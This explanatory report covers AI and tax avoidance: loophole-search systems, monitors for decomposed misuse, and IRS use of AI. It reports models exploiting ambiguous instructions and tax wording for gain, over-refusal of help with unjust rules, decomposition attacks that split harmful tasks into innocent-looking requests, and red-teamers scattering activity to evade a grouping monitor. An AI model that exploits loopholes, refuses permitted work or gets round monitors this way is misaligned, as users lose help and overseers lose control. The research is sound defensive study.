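The system is meant to let people who can't program add a law in plain language, which a language model translates into Prolog. In one test, the models had to express the conditions that a company is based in Ireland, is not managed from there and is a holding company. Even on prompts this short, the models' success depended on their settings, and some settings never produced a correct answer. Fratrič and colleagues call translation the main bottleneck and report that even larger models were not good enough. Those models date from early 2025 or earlier. Current models write code far better, so short conditions like these are probably no longer much of an obstacle.

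Other difficulties would remain even if every line of code were correct. Somebody has to choose which laws to include, and the researchers included the provisions the Double Irish needed. Rediscovering the structure shows that the search works on a small, well-chosen set of rules. Finding an unknown scheme in a whole tax code is much harder. Legal language can also have several defensible translations into code. The researchers treat this as a feature and let users add competing interpretations, but the loopholes the search finds will then depend on which interpretations users add.

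Anti-abuse standards are the hardest part of the law to translate into a formal model, because economic substance can't be reduced to a checklist. If the formal model omits these standards, the system finds plans that satisfy the text of the law, and a person must decide whether a court would uphold them.

*Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier system, STEALTH, that searched for tax schemes and audit methods together. It represented a scheme as a sequence of transactions that each looked compliant, and an audit method as a score sheet for spotting suspicious patterns. If d is the loss that a scheme lets the taxpayer deduct and s is its audit score, the scheme's fitness is d(1 − s) and the auditor's is −d(1 − s). The two sides evolved against each other, and the results oscillated as auditors caught one kind of scheme and evaders moved to another.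 Hemberg and colleagues had in mind a real tax shelter called BOSS, which promoters adapted into a variant known as "Son of BOSS" after auditors learned to detect the original.

### Whether discovery and detection are one skill

Liu and colleagues suggest that legislators could run the same search on a draft rule, and Fratrič and colleagues want public bodies to test every new law this way. For this purpose, finding loopholes and detecting their use are nearly the same skill, because a legislator who wants to repair a rule and an adviser who wants to exploit it both need to know what it permits.

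Finding a loophole and detecting a taxpayer who has used one both seem to require an understanding of the gap between a rule's text and its purpose, but the search systems show that finding a loophole can require less of it. SocioHack rewards points, and the formal model rewards profit after tax. Neither search has to represent what the legislature wanted, because the researchers can compare its finds with a known amendment or examine a jump in profit afterwards. An auditor deciding whether a particular plan is abusive has no such score to rely on.

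Experiments on ambiguous instructions also show that a model can understand the purpose of a request and still exploit its wording. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* describes a test in which a model was told to keep as many of its objects as possible before a user asked for "some" of them. Nearly all the models correctly answered that the user wanted more than one. Llama 3.1 70B nevertheless gave away only one object in 318 of 480 trials, while the larger Qwen models usually gave more.

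The same study included an invented tax law of the form "A and B or C", which can be grouped in two ways. The researchers swapped the tax rates to see whether a model would change its reading to get the lower rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so more than the other commercial models, but it correctly predicted that the government would prefer higher tax only 38% of the time. Some models' stated reasoning was that high rates might reduce revenue. A model that predicts the government wants less tax may not be exploiting a loophole when it picks the lower rate. However, the taxpayer still gets the same benefit, and the model has misread the purpose of the law.

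SocioHack provides the most direct evidence against a single skill. When Liu and colleagues asked the policy model to examine the loopholes found during its training, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It was reliable on plans that used openly legal or ethical language but missed plans that relied on procedural ambiguity or on how institutions interact. The airline example suggests that some plans contain much ordinary advice, so a few of the misses may be defensible. The false-positive rate is also unknown because there was no matching set of innocent plans.

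False alarms matter much less to someone looking for a new scheme than to a tax authority. A detector that was wrong about 59 taxpayers out of 60 would be useless to the authority, but a searcher can discard 59 bad plans out of 60 if they can recognise the one that works. Checking whether a plan works is a separate difficulty, and most of the schemes generated from Shelter Check prompts failed that check.

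Detecting a scheme also requires facts that its designer already has. The learned rules do well in Fratrič and colleagues' study, where the simulated structures are fully visible. If 20 of 1,000 companies used the scheme, rules with a recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of 0.6% would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag six others. A real tax authority would see returns and selected documents, as in *Patel*, and would first have to find out who managed the Irish company and where. Fratrič and colleagues acknowledge that full information about sheltered income is unavailable in practice.

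Generating schemes and detecting them can still improve each other. The rules for recognising the Double Irish were learned from plans that the search had generated, and STEALTH tuned its audit scores against evolving schemes. Generated schemes can therefore supply examples for a detector even if the model that wrote them is poor at detection.

### Ability and willingness to help

A model that can find a loophole may refuse to, which would make it look less capable than it is. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) measured models' willingness to help people get round rules, using 1,290 invented requests. In most of them, including one from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, was unfairly applied, or deserved an exception in the user's case. The remaining requests were controls, in which a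 fair rule was properly applied.

Across 18 configurations, the models refused 75.4% of requests to get around defective rules, counting replies that offered sympathy or general information but no usable help as refusals. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the controls, so whether a rule deserved obedience made some difference to their responses.

The models refused 59.6% of requests about defective rules even after the researchers excluded those that called for dangerous knowledge, which could justify a refusal whatever the merits of the rule. Models in the GPT-5.4 family helped with 8% to 11% of requests about defective rules, while Grok-4 helped with 58%. Grok-4 also helped with a third of the controls, so its higher rate mainly reflected general permissiveness.

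Pattison and colleagues argue that models often recognise what is wrong with a rule and refuse the request anyway. They used a model to judge replies about defective rules, and it classified 57.5% as discussing whether the rule deserved compliance. Human reviewers thought the judge applied this label too readily, so the true share is probably lower. The pattern is still plausible, and it makes a refusal weak evidence about what a model understands.

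These results suggest that refusals depend partly on the surface features of a request, and SocioHack suggests the same. When Liu and colleagues told a model to "hack this system and find a loophole", it often refused. When they asked for a high score under the same regulation, it almost never refused and produced loopholes. The blunt prompt also left out the scoring rules, so the wording was not the only difference. Their settings with planted loopholes allow a closer comparison. The blunt prompt was refused far more often in realistic institutions than in invented worlds with the same loopholes, although a model might reasonably have less reason to refuse when the harm is to an imaginary guild.

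Pattison and colleagues required each user to ask for help doing what the rule prohibited. People who want a tax loophole usually intend to obey the text of the law and need not describe their plan as evasion. Gregory could have asked an adviser how to sell the Monitor shares at the lowest tax, as any honest client might.

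## Monitors that look for misuse split into harmless-looking steps

Judging each request by its surface features can also miss decomposed misuse, in which people divide a harmful task into requests that each look harmless alone. AI companies try to catch this with a monitor, a second system that reads an AI system's interactions and flags harmful ones. The monitor has to determine whether separate requests form one harmful project, much as a court applying the step-transaction doctrine decides whether separate steps form one transaction.

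Research on monitors is therefore useful evidence about connecting related steps, which the tax experiments barely tested. The Shelter Check files, for example, listed every step of a strategy in order and stated its goals. Monitoring research provides much less evidence about deciding whether a mismatch is abusive. Once a monitor has connected the parts of a password theft, nobody has to ask what a legislature intended, whereas the judges in *Liberty Global* still disagreed about the combined steps.

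### The three legal tests as questions for a monitor

Suppose Gregory's lawyer had asked an AI agent, in three separate conversations, for the papers to form Averill, transfer shares to it and dissolve it. Each request is routine legal work. The table adapts the three step-transaction tests to a series of requests like this.

| Legal test | Question about the requests | Evidence a monitor might have |
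|---|---|---|
| End result | Did the user plan them together to reach one outcome? | Stated goals, and whether one goal explains all the requests |
| Mutual interdependence | Would the product of one request be of little use without the others? | What the system has produced for the user so far |
| Binding commitment | Had the user already committed to a later step when making the first request? | A written plan or a scheduled action |

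Most monitors that researchers have tested use something close to the end-result question. The interdependence question relies less on what users say about themselves, which helps because anyone can attach an innocent explanation to a request. The binding-commitment question would catch very little misuse, since a user can usually stop at any point, as Gregory could.

Courts also limit how freely the government may treat separate steps as one transaction, and some of these limits would suit a monitor. The Tax Adviser reports that an overall plan is not enough by itself to justify combining steps, and that courts may leave steps separate if each has its own substance and business purpose. When a sole shareholder could easily have changed their mind, the Tax Court has demanded compelling evidence of a firm and fixed plan. The government's version of events must also account for all the results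 of the transaction, and the government generally cannot invent steps that nobody took.

By analogy, a monitor should give less weight to a request that is useful on its own, and should discount a theory that explains only the most suspicious requests in a long history. The second rule is hard to build in because several monitors save time by processing only the most suspicious fragments.

### Reading the conversation so far

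*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks for AI agents, image generators and question-answering systems. Each task has a version divided into harmless-looking requests, and these versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o.

After each new request, the proposed monitor reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that their combined purpose is harmful. It stops the conversation once the estimate crosses a threshold. A small general-purpose model with a carefully written prompt achieved a 93% defence success rate. It did better than o3-mini and Llama Guard 4, a model trained to classify unsafe content, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in many unrelated tasks and searched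 automatically for ways around it.

Chen, Joshi and colleagues call the problem "surprisingly easy" to guard against. But Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that the study's scoring credits any flag raised at or before the request that makes the harm achievable. A monitor that flagged the first request would get full credit, even if that request gave it no good reason to be suspicious. The 93% therefore shows that the monitor stopped most harmful projects in time, but not that it recognised the separate requests as parts of one project.

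### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues at Oxford built their benchmark to measure when a monitor raises its first flag. It has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Just over 1,700 involve tasks from DecomposedHarm, including 583 harmless ones, and in another 1,644 the agent refuses a harmful request partway through. The rest involve prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that the agent reads, such as an email.

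The *harm window* of a transcript runs from the agent's first commitment to a harmful action to the action that achieves the overall goal. In one 72-message transcript, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window therefore runs from 25 to 68. If *t* is the position of a monitor's first flag, *E* the start of the window and *X* its end, the monitor earns credit only when

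E ≤ t ≤ X

A flag at message 71 is too late to stop anything, but one at message 14 is early, because drafting an email harms nobody until the agent commits to sending it.

The table gives results for decomposed tasks with Gemma 4 as the monitor. The researchers allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of innocent transcripts, and chose the best threshold within that limit separately for recall and timing.

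| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The purpose of the tasks, given the full history | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the full history | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another call to the model picked from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

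Reading the full history clearly helps. The first and third rows give the clearest comparison, because both monitors judge the agent's action and differ mainly in how much they read. Adding the history raised the AUC from 0.904 to 0.952 and recall by about 16 points. But an AUC of 0.904 without any history also means that many of these projects could be detected from a single message. The tasks are evidently less well disguised than the definition of decomposed misuse suggests, so they are an easier test of whether monitors can connect steps than they seem.

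The timing results are much weaker. The best monitor placed its first flag inside the window in only about half of the harmful transcripts. With another model, Qwen3.6, the best figure was 53.8%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same innocent transcripts they used to measure false positives. When they set each threshold beforehand on separate transcripts, Gemma's best result fell to 37.8%.

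Almost all the flags outside the window came early, and early flags usually had a good basis. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a forged document, which their labelling rules deliberately place before the window. Two fell on steps that were arguably already harmful, and one had no good basis.

Whether an early flag is also a mistake depends on what it triggers. If it prompts a closer look, the early warning is valuable. If it ends the conversation, it punishes someone who has harmed nobody and might still stop, like the sole shareholder who could have changed their mind. The start of the window is also debatable. Language models chose it for these transcripts, and when a second model labelled 40 of them, it chose the same message in 27.

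### Judging requests and judging actions

Two kinds of monitor that perform about equally well on decomposed tasks perform very differently on prompt-injection transcripts. Each of these transcripts contains a malicious instruction, but in the innocent ones the agent ignores it. The monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.521. When the researchers told it to judge the agent's latest action and use everything else only as context, the AUC rose to 0.985.

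The two monitors read the same history, so most of the improvement came from the question they were asked. This is encouraging for substance-over-form judgments, because a short instruction was enough to redirect the model from alarming words to what the agent had done. A tax file that describes a lawful transaction in suspicious language would test the same ability.

Both kinds of monitor have more trouble with refusals. Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful transcripts up to the first harmful point and then had the agent refuse. On most of the models they tried, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts because of the preparation that came before the refusal. The monitor that judged purpose flagged 95% of them with Gemma 4, and gave the refusal message an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10, apparently because it counted a refusal to help with fraud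 as further evidence of fraud.

The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent never did anything harmful. A company searching for malicious users might disagree, since the user did make the requests. But the researchers' view seems right for deciding whether to interrupt the agent, because stopping an agent that has already refused prevents no harm. Similarly, a tax authority has no tax benefit to deny if a taxpayer abandons a scheme before claiming one.

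### Keeping track of one user across conversations

A cumulative monitor loses its advantage if it starts again with each conversation. Azarafrooz (2026) found in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* that giving a model the entire record was not enough to fix this. His benchmark has two sets of 54 scenarios, and the harder set includes attacks that no single conversation reveals. Recall fell by roughly half from the easier set to the harder one, both for a monitor that read one conversation at a time and for one that read the full log in order, even though the log fitted easily within the model's context window.

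A monitor that kept only the 50 most telling fragments in memory held up better on both sets. The experiment was small and used only Claude models to judge the material, but it suggests that a model may have every step available and still not connect them. An auditor who loads years of a company's records into a model therefore can't be sure that it has compared the relevant transactions.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, replaced the open-ended question with a checklist. Experts list the components that each kind of harmful project requires. After each conversation, a model reads only the AI system's outputs and marks which components they contain, giving a row of ones and zeros, *v*. The user's inventory *V* combines the rows from all *n* conversations:

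V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Once any conversation has produced a component, it stays in the inventory, and repeating it or adding innocent conversations doesn't change the inventory. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a chosen share of a project's components.

Magnet comes close to applying the interdependence test, since it relies on what the user has obtained and ignores the reasons the user gave. Across 336 scenarios, its recall was 75.0%, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each conversation separately. A monitor that kept the 20 most suspicious messages reached 72.0%, so most of the gain came from combining conversations, and Magnet's checklist added little. The checklist mattered more when the researchers filled the history with 25 copies of one session, which reduced the 20-message monitor's recall to 43%, compared with 66% for Magnet.

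The checklist has the same weakness as a specific anti-avoidance provision, because it catches only projects whose components somebody has already listed. It also has no equivalent of the rule that a step with its own substance may stand alone. Magnet would add two components together even if each had served a different legitimate purpose, months apart.

### Grouping activity across accounts

Tracking one user does not help if the related activity comes from several accounts. Anthropic identified a real campaign against about thirty targets in 2025 by joining evidence from separate sessions after the fact. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to do the joining while requests were still arriving. Their monitor handles each new request in five steps:

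1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation, and scores them for suspicion from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that conversations with similar content have similar lists.
3. The system compares the embedding with the average of each existing group of conversations. It adds the conversation to the closest groups, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
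4. Each group keeps its most suspicious past entries, from any account, with duplicates removed. The system checks whether the new request is fairly suspicious by itself, or whether the highest scores in the group add up to more than a set threshold.
5. If either is true, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related entries and decides whether to allow it. Otherwise the request goes through.

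The design allows several mildly suspicious conversations to trigger a review that none would trigger alone. It also added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic, because it compared each request with a few group averages instead of every past conversation and rarely ran the more intensive review.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 cybersecurity tasks that a coordinating agent had divided among other agents. They hid the conversations among harmless ones from coding and web-chat datasets. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The table compares the new monitor with an ordinary one that reads each conversation separately.

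| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grouping | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Grouping, strict setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary, strict setting | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary, looser setting | about 85% | 9.01% |

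Grouping also caught campaigns sooner. With 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, the slowest detections (99th percentile) came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for an ordinary monitor, which also caught fewer campaigns.

More innocent traffic made the task harder. Catching roughly 85% of campaigns meant refusing about 3% of innocent conversations at the lower traffic level and 4.3% at the higher one. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over the ordinary monitor also narrows, but this is less clear from the recall figures. The lead in recall was 6 to 12 points at the lower level and about 11 at the higher. A real service would probably have far more than 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, so the advantage there is uncertain.

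Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that it could scatter related activity over neighbouring groups, so the final version compares a request with several groups. Ambiguous entries also stayed in a group's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers reduced both weaknesses but do not claim to have solved the problem.

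The grouping step is limited because it joins conversations that are similar, whereas the step-transaction tests join steps that depend on each other or serve one plan. Gregory's steps were a company formation, a share transfer and a dissolution, which do not much resemble one another. Conversely, 200 students working on the same security exercise would send very similar requests without sharing a plan. The language model in the last step has to sort out such cases, but it receives only the groups that this step produces.

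### Where the legal parallel fails

A court decides after the events, using evidence that both sides have had a chance to gather and dispute. In the Ninth Circuit's *Linton v. United States* (2011), a couple put cash, securities and land into a family company and gave interests in it to trusts for their children. They could claim a discount on the value of the gifts if they had funded the company first, but probably not if they had made the gifts first.

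The couple signed the gift documents on January 22, 2003 but left them undated. Their lawyer filled in that date months later, then testified that the correct date was January 31. The trial court ruled for the government without a trial, and added that the step-transaction doctrine would apply under any of the three tests. The appeals court reversed that judgment eight years after the gifts. Even with testimony, tax returns and a valuation report, it concluded that it could not determine from the record when the gifts took effect.

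A monitor has a record of the order of the requests to the second, but unlike a court, it lacks information about who is making them, what that person does elsewhere and what they will do with the results. It may also have only moments to decide. A court can correct the tax on a transaction years later, but nobody can recall stolen data. A monitor therefore has to act on evidence that a court would consider incomplete.

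Courts can also look back as far as they need to. Wood LLP notes that a longer gap generally makes steps harder to join, but cites a 1953 decision that joined steps several years apart. A monitor's designer has to choose in advance how long to keep records. Deleting them too soon means missing misuse that is spread over a long period, but keeping them longer means storing more information about innocent people and giving old, ambiguous entries more time to cause false alarms.

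A user whom a monitor blocks may have a perfectly good explanation but no chance to give it before the refusal, whereas the Lintons could call their accountant as a witness and challenge the government's account of the dates. In the cross-account system, part of the evidence is other people's conversations, which the company could hardly show to the user even if it offered an appeal.

### How often a flag is right

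Misuse is rare in ordinary traffic, and this changes what a recall of 95.6% means. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has the recall and false-positive rate of the full-history monitor that judges purpose, 0.956 and 0.10. In a million conversations:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags about 96 of them;
- 999,900 are innocent, and the monitor flags 99,990 of them.

With a harmful share *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

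precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Here that comes to 0.0000956 / (0.0000956 + 0.09999), or just under 0.1%. About one flag in a thousand is right.

The harmful share of one in 10,000 is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend much on its exact value. If misuse were ten times as common, about 99 in 100 flags would still be wrong. At the original share, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 innocent conversations, roughly a thousandth of the benchmark rate, for half of the flags to be right.

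Raising the threshold may not reduce false positives enough. Most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested could work within a 10% limit on false positives. At a 2% limit, however, five of the six main combinations of monitor and task for Gemma 4 had no usable threshold, because too many innocent transcripts received top or nearly top scores. The innocent transcripts for decomposed tasks were ordinary multi-step jobs, and honest work that closely resembles misuse would probably produce more false alarms.

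A second check would help, but most flags would still be wrong. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 91 correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones, so about one in 110 would be right. Two models reading the same conversation are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

A larger share of flags is correct when the target is more common. If 20 of 1,000 tax arrangements were abusive, about one flag in six would be correct at the same recall and false-positive rate. That could be a reasonable starting point for choosing which arrangements an expert should examine, but it would be a very poor basis for denying anyone a tax benefit.

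### The cost to innocent users

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after it. If each flag blocks a conversation, this monitor interrupts one innocent conversation in ten. If false alarms were random, someone who has 30 conversations a month would have about a 96% chance of at least one interruption. They probably would not be random, because security staff, fraud investigators and crime novelists have honest reasons to discuss suspicious things and would likely receive far more than their share.

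If a human reviews each flag instead, they read about a thousand innocent people's conversations to find one harmful one. This avoids interrupting those people but intrudes on their privacy, and reviewers who almost never see a true case may stop looking carefully. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn against taking their high AUC scores as proof that these monitors are ready to control real traffic.

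Joining steps makes the privacy problem worse because the monitor has to store data. A monitor that checks one conversation at a time can discard it afterwards, but Magnet has to keep a record of each user, and the system that Brown and colleagues built has to keep suspicious excerpts and compare them with other people's conversations. Isak and Dressman suggest that following a person across accounts would require identifiers that are harder to change, such as payment details, device fingerprints or internet addresses. Families, offices and universities often share an internet address, so a system that tracked people by address could combine several people's harmless requests into what looks like one project.

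Magnet's inventory needs to keep only a list of components for each user, which reveals much less than the conversations would. But a reviewer cannot tell from the list whether two components ever belonged together, so checking a flag fairly would still require keeping the conversations or asking the user.

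## What tax authorities and tax advisers use today

In enforcement, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses AI mainly to help decide which returns its staff should examine, and it is starting to use AI to help staff assemble cases. AI flags can help a tax authority choose returns to examine even if only one in six is correct. No public document appears to describe an IRS tool that decides whether an arrangement is abusive.

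| Function | What the AI does | Who decides | Component judgments involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking returns | Scores returns for risk or flags anomalies | An official decides whether to open an audit | None directly |
| Assembling a case | Organises and summarises documents | An employee decides on the assembled file | Part of finding the facts behind the labels |
| Deciding that an arrangement is abusive | No known use | Auditors, IRS lawyers and, if the taxpayer contests the result, a court | All four |

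### Picking out unusual returns

The fullest public account of AI use at the IRS is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In June 2025 the IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active uses of AI, up from 10 in August 2022. Some of the increase came from dozens of projects that had started before August 2022 but were listed only later. The IRS classed 43 of the 126 as tax compliance or fraud detection, and 18 of those were in operation.

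In most of the compliance tools, the AI gives a return a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official decides whether to act on it. GAO found two tools that act without human review, both concerning identity theft. One pauses a refund when a return appears to use a stolen identity, and an employee then decides whether to release the refund. The other determines whether taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had previously flagged receive relief.

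None of this requires a language model. Two of the IRS's AI projects date from 2008, and a statistical model can find an unusual return from its numbers alone. But an unusual return is not necessarily abusive. Liberty Global's $2.4 billion deduction would probably have stood out in any ranking by size, and the lawful mortgage losses in *Cottage Savings* might have too. An abusive scheme with ordinary amounts might not stand out.

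Wealthy people often use large partnerships to reduce tax through complicated structures, so these partnerships' returns are more likely to call for substance-over-form judgments. The IRS uses AI-assisted models to screen those returns, according to Olshan's *CLIENT ALERT*, a law firm's note to its clients. The models can flag a return for an auditor, but the auditor still has to work out what the transactions did and whether they should be considered together.

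Taxpayers must report listed transactions, so the IRS can find those who comply by reading their disclosures. Taxpayers are harder to find if they don't report, or if they have changed a detail of the transaction and believe they no longer have to. The IRS may be using a model to look for them, but outsiders would not necessarily know, because the agency treated 65 of its 126 AI uses as too sensitive to publish or as research exempt from publication.

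Some evidence suggests that the selection models choose poorly. The tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes reports that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, found that a high percentage of the resulting audits ended with no change to the tax. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) recommended using audit results to monitor and refine the models. That would help, but an audit can end with no change either because the return was correct or because the auditor missed something or gave up.

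### Assembling a case

On November 13, 2026, an IRS official described a pilot that comes closer to legal work. Bracken (2026), in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, reports that existing machine-learning models flag anomalies in returns, and the IRS then compares the flagged returns with other data to find those with a high risk of identity theft or fraud. An AI agent would take over some of the later work. Jim Clifford, who directs the IRS unit responsible for checking returns, wants it to "review the response, summarize it, build a case, and hand it off" to an employee. He said people would still make the judgments, and gave no date for deployment.

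The pilot concerns fraud, which usually depends on whether a document or an identity is genuine. Gregory's papers were genuine, so a tool that checked only for that would not have flagged them.

Even so, whoever assembles a file influences the decision. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, gives a hypothetical example. The IRS is holding a taxpayer's return for an identity check, so she sends a lease, a utility bill and an employer's letter. The tool summarises them as "address documents provided", and an employee working through a queue reads only the summary and keeps the hold. The taxpayer cannot tell which of her pages the employee saw. Thornhill notes that the published account of the pilot does not settle whether employees will receive the original pages or whether the IRS will keep the summaries.

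An omission could matter even more in an avoidance case. In *Patel*, a summary could have accurately listed the insurance policies and proof of payment but left out the assistant's message asking for the maximum amount the businesses could pay in. A summary can also leave out the only letter showing a genuine business reason. Deciding what to keep requires some idea of which facts matter under the doctrine, so a tool meant only for clerical work would be making part of the judgment.

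Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reports that the IRS was introducing Salesforce's AI agents in its Office of Chief Counsel, its appeals office and the Taxpayer Advocate's office. These offices handle legal disputes but also a lot of routine paperwork, so the agents may not be doing any legal analysis.

GAO also found that the IRS had left several AI-enabled tools off its inventory. IRS officials said contractors supplied the tools to help build criminal cases.

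### Testing and error rates

The number of ways the IRS uses AI has kept growing. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was using AI for hundreds of purposes and in some cases had not yet assessed the risks. The underlying TIGTA report, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, also covers the agency's checks on data for high-impact uses, for which federal guidance requires extra safeguards. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four of five cases had no testing documentation.

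Five cases are a small sample, and IRS staff told TIGTA that they had checked the data. The tools may have been tested, but without the paperwork an outsider cannot repeat the tests or find out how often a tool is wrong. The IRS agreed with TIGTA's recommendations and promised to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact uses it had already deployed. Its AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025, leaving fewer people to do such work.

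The accuracy figures officials do give are hard to interpret. Clifford said the IRS was "99% accurate" in thwarting attempted identity-theft refund fraud, but Thornhill points out that it is unclear what the figure measures. If it is the share of attempted thefts that the IRS stops, it is a form of recall and does not measure how many honest taxpayers had their refunds held. If it is the share of all returns that the IRS classifies correctly, even a useless tool could score high. If one return in a hundred were fraudulent, a tool that approved every return would be 99% accurate.

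Neither figure would measure how well the IRS identifies transactions without economic substance. To measure that, the agency would need specialists to examine a sample of returns in full, including returns its models had not flagged.

### The economic substance doctrine after 2010

After Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into section 7701(o) in 2010, the IRS hardly used it for about a decade. In 2024 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists traced this to a July 2011 directive from the head of the IRS's large business division.

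The directive made it slow and awkward for agents to raise the doctrine. Agents had to notify the taxpayer as soon as they considered asking for approval, and had to analyse more than two dozen factors before making the request. A senior executive then had to let the taxpayer respond before the agent could get approval. Three sentences in the directive came word for word from a 66-page letter in which tax lawyers had urged the IRS to restrict its use of the new law. At least four of the lawyers who worked on the letter were at the division head's former firm.

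Some central control was defensible because Congress had attached a severe penalty to a doctrine whose scope it left undefined, and agents had little experience with the new statute. The IRS also told ICIJ that taxpayers affected by its policies should have an opportunity to comment. These reasons are more persuasive for the first year or two of central control than for all eleven years.

One agent told ICIJ about an audit of a wealthy person who had avoided millions of dollars in tax through manoeuvres to which the agent thought the doctrine could apply. IRS lawyers considered the approval process too burdensome, and the agent never tried to use the doctrine again. Monte Jackel, a former senior IRS lawyer, said the doctrine was "a dead letter" for a decade or so.

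The IRS removed several of the restrictions in 2022. In June 2024 it announced an initiative against abusive partnerships, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that many of the transactions violated the doctrine. The government won *Liberty Global* in October 2023 and again on appeal in 2026, and it won *Patel* in 2025. But TIGTA reported in 2024 that the IRS could not say in how many cases its examiners had considered the doctrine. The evidence that they seldom did so therefore comes from people who worked at the IRS and from the small number of court decisions. Nobody can measure how much has changed since 2022.

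### Whether detection was the bottleneck

In the cases that agents noticed, the main obstacle seems to have come after detection. The agent who spoke to ICIJ had already found a suspicious arrangement and identified the relevant doctrine. The government also didn't need an AI detector to find Liberty Global's scheme, because in 2020 the company requested a $110 million refund based on it. A better detector in 2015 might mostly have given agents more cases that they felt unable to pursue.

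These examples are biased because they include only cases that somebody noticed. They don't show how many schemes went unnoticed, and the number could be large. Detection may also have been a serious problem, obscured by the approval process.

A tool that assembled cases might have helped agents with the directive's factors by gathering evidence on each one, but it could not have given them permission to use the doctrine or made IRS lawyers more willing to defend it in court.

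Staffing is now a more obvious constraint. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and that more than 4,000 hires in 2026 left its headcount mostly unchanged. One official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for prioritising audits because the programme might no longer have staff to conduct them. If a team can complete only 20 audits a year, a better model can help it choose which returns to audit, but the other flagged returns will still go unexamined.

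IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits also mean less information for improving the models. The years in which agents avoided the doctrine may have left another gap in the data. Suppose an auditor suspected that a transaction lacked economic substance but dropped the issue because approval was too difficult, and the audit ended with no change. A model trained on that result would learn to treat similar transactions as safe. TIGTA's proposal to feed audit results back into the models is sensible, but for this doctrine someone would first have to separate the taxpayers who were right from those the IRS chose not to challenge.

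### What advisers use

Advisers' tools are even harder to assess. A firm that uses AI to find a valuable tax strategy has good reason to keep both the strategy and the method private, and vendors usually demonstrate the cases that worked. The Shelter Check experiment is better evidence of what such a tool can do than a product description. It used general-purpose models, so an adviser could have tried the same thing without a specialised product.

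In June 2026 the IRS issued preliminary guidelines on practitioners' use of AI. Gaetano (2026), in *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros*, reports that they call on firms to exercise due diligence on AI outputs and to pass AI-related savings on to clients. For a planning tool, due diligence ought to involve more than checking that the cited provisions exist and that the steps satisfy them. The new straddle strategy from the Shelter Check experiment passed such a check, but the researchers later thought it would probably lose in court.

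The client may bear the cost if an adviser misjudges a transaction's substance. ICIJ obtained leaked contracts from after 2010 in which the accounting firms PwC and Deloitte disclaimed responsibility for certain penalties under the economic substance doctrine. The contracts predate current AI tools, but they show that advisers saw the doctrine as a risk to themselves.

Advisers also pay attention to how often the IRS enforces the law. After the 2011 directive, one of the lawyers behind the 66-page letter compared the doctrine to Santa Claus, "more talked about than seen". When the IRS loosened the restrictions in 2022, the accounting firm EY told clients to focus on protecting themselves from penalties. An adviser can't tell whether a scheme will save money without predicting whether anyone will challenge it and whether a court would uphold it.

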